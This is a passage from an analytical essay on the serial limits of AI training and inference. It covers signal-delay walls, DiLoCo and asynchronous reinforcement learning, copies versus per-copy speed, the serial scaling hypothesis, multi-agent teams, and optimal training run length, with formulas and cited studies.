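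| Estimate | Batch size (tokens) | Run length | Delay per layer | Layers | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 4 million | 3 months | 36 µs | 100 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Epoch AI, within servers | 60 million | 9 months | 120 µs | about 850 | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Epoch AI, between servers | 60 million | 9 months | 400 µs | about 700 | 7 × 10³⁰ |

The layer counts for the Epoch AI study follow from its other figures. Its larger batches and longer run allow 45 times as many tokens for the same time per update, but deeper models and longer delays cancel most of that advantage. Including its other uncertainties, the study's range is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP if batches grow with model size. The lower end happens to equal Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit for efficient runs, but it is an estimate of the absolute wall under less favourable assumptions.

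All these figures depend heavily on batch size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches were about 24 times the size in the first row of the table. For a model without experts, that change alone would raise the wall more than 500-fold. For models with experts, the formula divides the wall by the ratio of total weights to the weights that process each token, which offsets part of this increase. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the wall could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP if batch size could grow much faster than the number of layers. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

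Current runs take far longer than signal delays require. Over DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 350,000 updates, these delays would add up to only 13 minutes at 36 microseconds per layer, and to less than two and a half hours at 400 microseconds. SK Telecom's updates took about 50 seconds each, while a delay of 400 microseconds per layer gives a minimum of 24 milliseconds per update for a model of the same depth. Developers can't finish such runs in a day because they would need too many chips, each working less efficiently. Power and chip supply also limit the size of runs more tightly than delays do, since Epoch AI expected them to allow runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

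### Training with rare communication

Developers short of power at one site may want to spread a run over several data centres. The chips then have to combine their gradients over long-distance cables. Epoch AI estimates the time for one exchange, at 8 bits per parameter, as

exchange time ≈ 16 × parameters / bandwidth in bits per second + two round-trip delays

For a model with a trillion parameters and a link that carries a trillion bits a second, one exchange takes about 16 seconds. If the chips could not calculate during exchanges, a run of 350,000 updates would spend 65 days on exchanges alone.

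Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way round this in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of chips, or worker, starts with the same weights and makes many updates on its own share of the data. The workers then exchange their weight changes, and a second optimiser uses the average change to update the shared weights, from which all workers continue. With 500 updates between exchanges, the 350,000-update run needs 700 exchanges, which take about three hours instead of 65 days.

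In the original experiments, which used small language models, training with eight workers that communicated every 500 updates did as well as ordinary training, which combines gradients at every update. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the method and found that its performance relative to ordinary training improved as models grew.

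DiLoCo reduces the need for fast links between workers. Each worker must still run its updates and layers in order, with the same signal delays at every layer, so the latency wall is unchanged for a given number of updates.

Adding workers shortens the chain of updates only if they can share the data without making the model worse. This limit is much the same as the limit on batch size. In the original DiLoCo experiments, one worker that made eight times as many updates produced a better model than eight workers running in parallel on the same total amount of data. However, Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does, so it may save some serial time as well as bandwidth.

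### Waiting for rollouts

An update in reinforcement learning also has to wait for rollouts, which take longer if the task involves running programs or loading web pages. If every update waits for a two-hour task, 1,000 successive updates take 83 days. Extra chips then only allow more rollouts per update.

Suppose most attempts at a set of tasks finish in 20 minutes and a few take two hours. If the model is updated only after all of them finish, most of the chips are idle for 100 of every 120 minutes. Cutting off the slow attempts would save time, but the model would learn less from the long tasks that the developer may care about most.

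Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting. One group of chips generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights as soon as enough rollouts have arrived. Some rollouts therefore come from weights that are a few updates old, and the gradient computed from them is for a slightly different model from the current one. To compensate, the training software can give each rollout more or less influence depending on how likely the current model would have been to produce it.

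In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2025), Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot asynchronously about 40% faster than with synchronous training and reached the same final performance. Fu, Gao and colleagues described another asynchronous training system, AReaL, in 2025. On mathematics and coding problems, it trained models up to about 2.8 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, and the models did as well or better. AReaL can interrupt a rollout, load the new weights and continue from the same point.

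In the same experiments, without a correction for the age of the data, AReaL's models did worse as the rollouts became more outdated. With the correction, a lag of several updates did little harm, but removing the limit on lag altogether still lowered the final score.

Most of the measured speed-up comes from keeping chips busy, but asynchronous training also shortens the serial chain, because several generations of rollouts can overlap. If a rollout may be k updates out of date when it is used, the minimum becomes

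minimum duration ≈ number of updates × rollout time / (k + 1)

With a permitted lag of seven updates, the 1,000 updates with two-hour tasks take about 10 days instead of 83. This assumes that there are enough chips to run eight generations of rollouts at once and that the lag does not increase the number of updates needed. The AReaL tests used problems that a model can attempt in minutes, so it is unclear how well the second assumption holds for tasks that last hours.

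### Whether longer tasks should slow AI progress

In *Questions about the Future of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI progress would slow down as tasks got longer. His example was a model that has to do two hours of computer work before anyone can check it. By 2026 he was asking why the slowdown had not happened. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he gives two reasons for having expected one: longer tasks provide less feedback per unit of compute, and developers could not keep increasing the compute for reinforcement learning as steeply as they had between GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

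Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, replied that developers may be using their existing chips far more efficiently. He thinks the efficiency of complicated software depends more on avoiding silly mistakes than on brilliant ideas. He repeats a story that an early GPT-4 run added up many small values in a number format that was too imprecise. Fixing such errors could save more compute than longer tasks add. This is plausible, but he has no measurements of how much compute such errors waste, and says that even people inside AI laboratories probably do not know.

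He also doubts that anyone can tell how fast AI is improving. People easily notice the mistakes of models less capable than themselves, but struggle to rank models that roughly match or exceed their own ability. If he is right, progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, and Patel's prediction would be untested rather than refuted.

Finally, he argues that intelligence is only one of the things that make a model useful. A better working memory, familiarity with common tools or more persistence can also let it finish longer tasks, and developers may be able to add these with little compute. He suspects that models became more persistent because developers trained them on longer and longer tasks. Long rollouts use more compute, but if he is right, models learn something from them that they don't learn from short ones.

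Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast for 2026, from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to considerably faster progress. One reason is that models can complete far longer software tasks than expected, provided the results are easy to check. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, because software can score them automatically. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the recent pace may be temporary, because developers sped up progress by rapidly scaling reinforcement learning, which they could probably not continue for much more than another year.

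Patel and Goedecke discuss compute but not waiting time. If tasks become ten times as long, a developer with ten times the compute can run the same number of rollouts, but each rollout still takes ten times as long. With day-long rollouts, 1,000 synchronous updates would take 1,000 days, and overlapping eight generations of rollouts would still take 125 days.

As tasks get longer, the time spent waiting for a model to finish them need not grow as fast. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model may finish in a fraction of that. Developers can also score parts of a long task separately, or train on short tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones. Rapid progress so far is therefore compatible with a serial limit, which would begin to matter once useful training requires many successive updates on tasks that take the model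 itself a day or more.

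## Theory and experiments on running more copies or letting one copy think longer

When a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the finished model. A cluster that trained a model with N parameters on D tokens has performed about 6ND arithmetic operations, while generating a token takes only the 2N of a forward pass. If the cluster works just as efficiently afterwards, then in the same length of time it can generate

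6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Dividing by the length of the run and by the speed of one copy gives the number of copies that can work at once:

number of copies = 3 × training tokens / (length of run × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same cluster can use the model to generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, it can run about 116,000 copies at once.

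In this formula, the number of copies does not depend on the size of the model, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. Training on more data raises the number of copies. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer whose cluster grows a hundredfold can run ten times as many copies of a model ten times as large.

Lukas Finnveden made a similar estimate for the whole world in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. He imagined a year-long training run on a quarter of the GPUs and similar chips then in existence. The same chips could then generate at least 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second. He concluded that a developer able to train a highly capable model will always have the compute to run a huge number of copies. He thought the harder question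 was whether that many copies can divide the work usefully.

The estimate of 116,000 depends on the assumption of equal efficiency. If the chips use their arithmetic capacity only a fifth as well when generating text, the number falls to about 23,000. Long documents and long chains of reasoning lower it further, because each new token takes more arithmetic and memory as the preceding text grows.

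Better software also increases the number of copies that the same chips can run. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls three- to tenfold a year, excluding improvements in chips. They used the prices of open-weight models because any company can host them, so competition should keep prices close to cost. At that rate, the chips that run 116,000 copies today could run between 350,000 and 1.2 million copies of an equally good model a year later.

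The range is wide because two methods produced different estimates. Prices fell about twelvefold a year when tracking the cheapest model in each band of benchmark scores, but three- to fourfold in a regression over all the models. Prices for input text also fell almost twice as fast as prices for output text, and most of the text involved when a model reasons at length is output.

### Why one copy has a speed limit

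A bigger cluster does not make each copy write faster. At 50 tokens a second, one copy produces about 390 million tokens in 90 days. Reasoning that needed a billion tokens in sequence would take one copy 231 days, even if 116,000 other copies were available.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what sets this speed. To generate one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, or at least those it needs if the model is a mixture of experts. An H100 takes about as long to read the weights as to do the arithmetic for 300 requests, so a provider can serve about 300 users together at the speed of one. Serving fewer leaves the arithmetic units idle and makes each token more expensive without generating it any faster.

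The provider can shorten the reading time by dividing the weights among several GPUs. These GPUs then have to combine their results four times in every layer, and the more of them take part, the longer each exchange takes. In Erdil's simplest model of several GPUs, G is their number, and

time per token = 8 microseconds × layers × (√G − 1) + size of weights / (G × memory bandwidth)

The first term grows with the number of GPUs and the second shrinks, so some number of GPUs is fastest, and a provider can't generate tokens any faster by paying for more. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 billion bytes of weights. It takes about 11 milliseconds to generate a token on 4 H100s, about 4.3 on 26, and about 6.2 on 100. It is slower on 100 than on 26 because the GPUs spend most of the time exchanging results.

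| Model | GPUs in the fastest arrangement | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 173 | 56 |

These figures are for H100s and short texts and leave out some fixed delays, so providers using the same chips should fall short of them. In 2024, the fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware served the two Llama models at about 400 and 150 tokens a second.

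The same equation implies that, at the fastest arrangement for a large model, the time per token is roughly proportional to the cube root of the reading time and to the two-thirds power of the signal delay. Doubling the memory bandwidth therefore makes the model about 26% faster, while halving the delay makes it about 59% faster. Since larger models also have more layers, Erdil estimates that the time per token grows as the square root of model size. Google's measurements on its own chips fit this well. Its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took, at best, 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

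Engineers can partly overcome the limit with speculative decoding, which can double inference speed at no extra cost, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work.

### The price of speed in copies

In the simplest model, running at the highest speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service. Erdil calls this model unrealistic because it assumes unlimited bandwidth between chips. With limited bandwidth, a provider that wants high speed has to serve fewer users at a time to reduce the data sent between chips, so the chips do less useful work and each token costs more.

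A developer with a fixed cluster then loses copies twice over. The cluster produces fewer tokens in total, and each copy uses more of them per second:

number of copies after speeding up = number before / (speed-up × rise in cost per token)

Anthropic's prices give a rough idea of how many copies must be given up to make the rest faster. In February 2026, the company began selling a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and six times the price, at $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). If the price reflected the compute used, each fast copy would need 15 times as much compute per second, because it would produce 2.5 times as many tokens with six times the compute per token. The compute that runs 116,000 copies at standard speed would then run about 7,700 in fast mode. Fast mode may have cost Anthropic less than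 its price suggests, because the price also depends on how much customers will pay for speed.

Speed has since become cheaper. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, still for a speed-up of at most 2.5 times. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic advised customers to keep fast mode for work such as live debugging and to run long unattended jobs at standard speed, even though those jobs have the most waiting time to save.

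A model reads text in parallel, so one copy can read what ten others have written far faster than it could have written it. This can make up for some of the slowness of writing. Finnveden suggests that a model could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought and then read all the results before splitting again. Each round takes only as long as one line of thought, but the rounds still have to run one after another.

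### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues use complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require, to define inherently serial problems, which cannot be solved without a long sequence of rounds. They hypothesise that in many important areas, progress requires more serial computation, and more parallel compute alone is not enough.

Liu and colleagues define parallel problems using circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before, and its width is the number of gates that work side by side. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a depth that grows very slowly, no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length, and a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. This class of problems is called TC, and any problem outside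 it is inherently serial.

Adding up a list of numbers can be done in parallel. With enough adders, a machine can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. A million numbers take only twenty rounds. In Rule 110, a simple game on a row of cells, each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours'. By contrast with addition, no one knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the 999 before it. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for all programs.

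A language model has a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Earlier researchers proved that a single forward pass through such a network, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Widening the layers does not help unless the width grows exponentially with the length of the problem, and a network that wide soon becomes impossible to build.

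A chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, removes this limit. On each pass through its layers, the model reads the tokens it has already written, so the result of one pass becomes an input to later ones. A 61-layer model that answers immediately performs 61 layer computations in sequence. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 610,000, and it can write more for a longer problem.

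Many copies could instead each guess the entire sequence of intermediate results and check all the steps in parallel, but a correct guess is usually far too unlikely for this to work. If each of 100 steps has two equally likely outcomes, a copy has about one chance in 10³⁰ of guessing the full sequence.

Diffusion models refine a whole output repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. Some researchers hope that diffusion will make language models faster, since it can produce many tokens at once. Liu and colleagues also prove that a diffusion model built on a fixed-depth network gains at most a constant amount of serial depth from its refinement steps, however many it takes, if the model is well trained and its output has a fixed size. Consistent with this, one diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

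### What the hypothesis leaves open

All of this depends on the unproven assumption that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps (the class P) lie outside TC. Most complexity theorists believe this. If it is false, every problem in P has a fast parallel solution and the distinction disappears.

The results also concern the worst case. A problem is inherently serial if no parallel method solves every instance of it efficiently, but a parallel method might still solve nearly all the instances that come up in practice, or come close enough to be useful. Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to show how instances differ. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others. Nobody has measured how much of research or programming resembles the hard puzzle, and Liu and colleagues call for benchmarks to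 measure this.

They prove nothing comparable about training. They prove that carrying out a good strategy requires serial computation in some specially constructed decision problems, but they argue only informally that finding one through reinforcement learning does too. Their argument is that the software cannot score an attempt accurately without going through its steps in order. Running more attempts in parallel makes the average score less noisy but does not shorten any single attempt.

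This argument concerns the length of one rollout. It does not establish how many updates must happen in sequence, which researchers have so far had to measure. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid robot better than one with four layers of 4,096, but that result concerns the depth of the network, not the length of training.

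### One long chain or many short ones

Experiments can test whether the choice between running more copies and letting one copy think longer matters on real questions. In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that using compute well at inference could help more than making a model larger. The same year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long chains of thought. Its launch chart showed accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising from roughly 20% to 80% with a hundred times more compute per question. The chart did not show whether many short attempts would have done as well.

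Two studies from 2025, both of which Liu and colleagues discuss, made that comparison with equal numbers of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model called L1 to keep its reasoning to a requested length. On all four of their mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning did better than majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Voting soon stopped helping, while longer reasoning continued to raise accuracy until the text no longer fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

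The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time to generate. At 50 tokens a second, one chain of 32,000 tokens takes nearly 11 minutes, while eight chains of 4,000 tokens take 80 seconds if they run side by side. Someone with plenty of chips and a short deadline might still prefer the vote. The long chain also uses somewhat more compute, because later tokens in a chain take more compute to generate. Both studies used relatively short problems, so they provide little evidence about work that takes a model days.

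### Why a reliable checker changes the result

Voting stops helping because extra attempts only make the model's most common answer more certain to win, and that answer can be wrong. If a model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts but gives the same wrong answer in 40%, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of attempts grows.

Now suppose that software can recognise a correct answer, as it can when a program has to pass a thorough set of tests or a proof has to satisfy a proof-checking program. One success is then enough, and the chance of getting at least one in k independent attempts is

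1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p at 30%, ten attempts succeed 97% of the time. Even with p at 1%, 500 attempts succeed more than 99% of the time, and they take no longer than one attempt if there are enough copies. A good checker therefore turns spare copies into better answers.

The checker has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the others, about half of the answers it passes are wrong, however many samples are drawn.

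Running more copies helps less on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, so at least one of a few dozen copies is very likely to succeed. It completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts and a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion, so even 116,000 copies would almost certainly all fail at the 200-step task.

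A checker that can assess each step, not only the final result, removes most of this difficulty. Ten copies can all attempt the first step, continue from a correct version, and repeat this for each later step, so they almost always finish 100 steps without a mistake. More copies make success at each step more likely, but the work still takes 100 rounds, one for each step.

### Dividing one task among several agents

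Copies can also take different parts of a task. A model that works in a loop of planning, acting and reading the results is usually called an agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

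The researchers tried four ways of organising a team. In independent teams, agents worked alone, and another model joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent handed out subtasks and reviewed the results. In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the problem, and hybrid teams combined discussion with a coordinator. A single agent received the same total number of steps as a whole team, so each team member had fewer.

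| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a centralised team of agents scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.35 for a single agent. The team's agents could study different sources, such as regulatory filings, at the same time, while a single agent had to take them in turn and ran out of steps before it had studied any in depth.

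In the planning task, which is based on Minecraft, an agent makes objects from raw materials. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

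Part of this loss comes from the rule that a team must share one agent's budget. A developer with 116,000 copies could give every member a full budget. That would help most where agents ran out of steps, but it would not shorten a sequence of dependent steps. However, Kim and colleagues scored only whether a task succeeded, so a team got no credit for finishing sooner.

They also found that errors grew 17-fold in independent teams but only about fourfold in centralised ones, where the coordinator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. This measure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The coordinator is itself a language model and can be wrong, so its checks are weaker than a set of tests.

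Teams tended to help less when the single agent was already good. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually lowered performance. If this holds for newer models, better models will reduce the benefit of teamwork on any given task, though harder tasks may become feasible. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases. For software and command-line work, each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

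*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that efficiency per token does not change in proportion to the number of agents in a team, and that unstructured communication limits how many can work together efficiently. A clear team structure reduces the communication overhead, much as it does among people. The paper's title refers to a 1975 book in which the engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

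### How much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning is the main way developers teach models to reason at length. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of its benefit had come from making long reasoning useful, and much less from making models better at a given length of reasoning.

He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier model that he took to be its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens it wrote and found a steady upward trend. He then measured how far the earlier model, which wrote much shorter answers, fell below this trend at its own answer length. That gap is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

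| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to each source. They measured the effect of training by switching off the model's separate thinking stage. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as the earlier one, so their figure for training included some benefit from length, which Ord's method corrects for.

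The division can mislead, because both parts of the gain required reinforcement learning. The earlier model had not learned to use extra length, so it could not have gained 45 points simply by writing 30 times as much. The figures also come from one pair of models, and Ord wanted to see the analysis repeated for other companies and for later generations, in which training might raise the whole trend.

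Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3 to compare the gains from longer thinking with those from more reinforcement learning. A hundred times more compute per answer raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At these rates, developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in thinking. They could make such increases while reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but Ord expected the easy gains to end once it used as much compute as the rest. He also thought that pretraining, the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text, had stalled, so he concluded that further gains from compute would come mainly from longer reasoning.

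A few readers disputed the claim about pretraining, though one of them agreed that scaling up reinforcement learning mostly amounts to scaling up inference. Two commenters cited an argument by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had disappointed many people, used only about ten times the compute of GPT-4, and data centres expected between 2028 and 2030 could allow another 120- to 250-fold increase. Nesov thought the results of the smaller increase were weak evidence about the larger one. He added that servers with enough memory to run very large reasoning models cheaply were only just arriving. Another critic pointed out that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of software repair. Ord answered that he accepted the underlying scaling laws but doubted the practical benefit of each further tenfold increase, and that the cost of running large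 models was one of the reasons for the stall.

If Ord is right about the source of the gains, they require much more serial time. At 50 tokens a second, a model that writes 30,000 tokens instead of 1,000 takes ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, and the same cluster completes about a thirtieth as many tasks a day. If inference gets cheaper at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, that would offset the thirtyfold increase in cost in one and a half to three years. The wait would shrink more slowly, because a model with a quarter of the parameters costs about a quarter as much to run but, by Erdil's square-root rule, writes only twice as fast.

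## Records of how long training runs last

If signal delays were the only limit, today's large training runs could finish within hours, but developers spend months on them. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about two weeks to train, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. xAI's Colossus supercomputer has enough arithmetic capacity to repeat GPT-3's run in under two hours, if engineers could spread the work over all its chips without losing efficiency. Developers have instead used the extra capacity to train larger models, and have also let the runs get longer.

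In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training runs for the largest language models were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, run length doubles about every two years. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of run length against publication date, using 38 models released after 2020 for which it had estimates of run length. Each model was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

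### How much longer runs added to training compute

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the chips' utilisation. Epoch AI estimated the yearly growth in chip count, chip speed and run length across 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest of its time.

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth (rounded) |
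|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 0.52 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53 times | 0.43 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 0.34 | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth. The increase in the number of chips contributed most, and its share rises to almost half if only the five largest models of each period are included.

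The three rates multiply to give growth of 3.6 times a year, while total training compute grew about 4.2 times a year. The two figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates suggested that utilisation grew about 1.1 times a year.

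If runs stopped getting longer and the other trends continued, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.2. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but these take time to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build, and that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait.

A longer run lets a developer use fewer chips. By Transformer's figures, a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 H100 GPUs to finish in the same 90 to 100 days as GPT-4, but fewer than 300,000 if it lasted nine months.

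### The longest sensible run

A very long training run commits the developer to chips and methods that others will soon improve on. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when this drawback outweighs the benefit of a longer run. It assumes a developer with a fixed budget that must finish a model by a fixed date, T. The developer buys all its chips on the day the run starts, S, and keeps the same training method throughout.

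Suppose that hardware and software together improve at a continuous rate g. The effective compute available by the deadline is then proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the quality of the chips and methods on the starting day, and the second is the time left to use them. Starting later raises the first and lowers the second. The best starting day is the one at which a small further delay neither adds nor removes compute, so the derivative with respect to S is zero:

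e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

This gives T − S = 1/g, so the developer should start training when the time left before the deadline is 1/g.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimates put software progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in hardware for a given price at 1.35 times. Yearly factors become continuous rates when one takes their logarithms:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

The best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval, which allows for uncertainty in both rates, runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

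The optimum is broad. With these rates, runs that end on the same date compare as follows:

| Length of run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer would lose only 6% of its effective compute by training for six months or a year instead of nine months, but more than half by training for two years. The loss grows gradually after nine months, so a company might still train for a year if it had a reason to.

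To estimate when training runs will stop getting longer, Epoch AI extended the trend in run length, a growth of 1.4 times a year, until it reached the best length. It repeated the calculation many times with rates drawn at random from their uncertainty ranges. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Working back along the trend from 8.6 months in May 2027 gives about seven months for a typical frontier run in October 2026.

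### Why the 2022 estimate was longer

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used almost the same rate for hardware, 0.281 a year, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.46 years. Their rate for software was much lower. They took it from a study of image recognition, which had found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. The continuous rate is ln 44 / 7 = 0.541, so

1/g = 1/(0.281 + 0.541) ≈ 1.22 years

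That is between 14 and 15 months. They expected the figure to be too high, because some methods for language models seemed to be improving faster than assumed. Nearly all of the later drop to 8.6 months comes from raising the assumed rate of improvement in methods from 1.7 times a year to 3 times.

The 2022 report also covered budgets, which had been growing much faster than hardware was improving. A developer that can spend only the money it has on the starting day also gains by waiting for a larger budget. With hardware and software improving and budgets growing at the 2022 rates, the best length for a training run falls to 6.5 months.

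### Chips added during a run

A developer that can buy more chips during a training run as money arrives has no need to delay the start for a larger budget. Sevilla and colleagues showed that in that case, when only hardware and budgets grow, the best length for a run depends on hardware alone. Epoch AI said it left budgets out in 2025 because it believed that engineers could add chips to a run in progress.

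However, in May 2026 Epoch AI added a case to the 2022 report in which the budget matters again. The developer still adds chips as money comes in, but has to keep the training method it started with. Write h, s and b for the continuous growth rates of hardware, software and budget. The best length L then satisfies

h × (1 + s/(h + b)) × L + s × b/(h + b)² × (e^((h + b)L) − 1) = 1

With no growth in budgets, this reduces to L = 1/(h + s), as before. Solving numerically with the 2022 rates gives 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 for a fixed budget. The run is shorter because a growing cluster does most of its computation near the end, so starting earlier adds relatively little compute but commits all the later compute to an older method.

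The same correction applies to the 2025 estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that training costs, measured at cloud rental prices, grow by a factor of 2.6 a year. If budgets grow at that rate and hardware and software improve at Epoch AI's 2025 rates, the best length for a training run is a little under seven months. The trend in run lengths would have reached that around late summer 2026, about nine months before the published date. Part of the growth in costs comes from longer runs, but excluding this raises the best length only to about 7.3 months.

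Developers add chips during some runs, as SK Telecom did with A.X K1. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger increase for Trinity Mini, a model with 26 billion parameters. Its developers went from 64 GPUs to 512 but only doubled the batch size, so each GPU processed 16 text sequences per update instead of 64. If the GPUs had stayed equally efficient, each update would have taken a quarter of the time.

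The team training Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, also improved the software during the run. They installed a newer version of the underlying program library, which made training about 5% faster. Before the last phase, they introduced a new way of mixing documents into batches. The loss then varied less from one update to the next, but the training data changed at the same time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

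If developers can adopt improvements in the middle of a run, they have less reason to wait for them. Only improvements that require a fresh start, such as a new network design, should count towards s. If half of software progress, measured in logarithms, is of this kind, the best run length with a fixed budget and the 2025 rates rises from 8.6 to about 14 months. Nobody has measured the actual share, which matters at least as much as the treatment of budgets.

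### Whether developers plan runs this way

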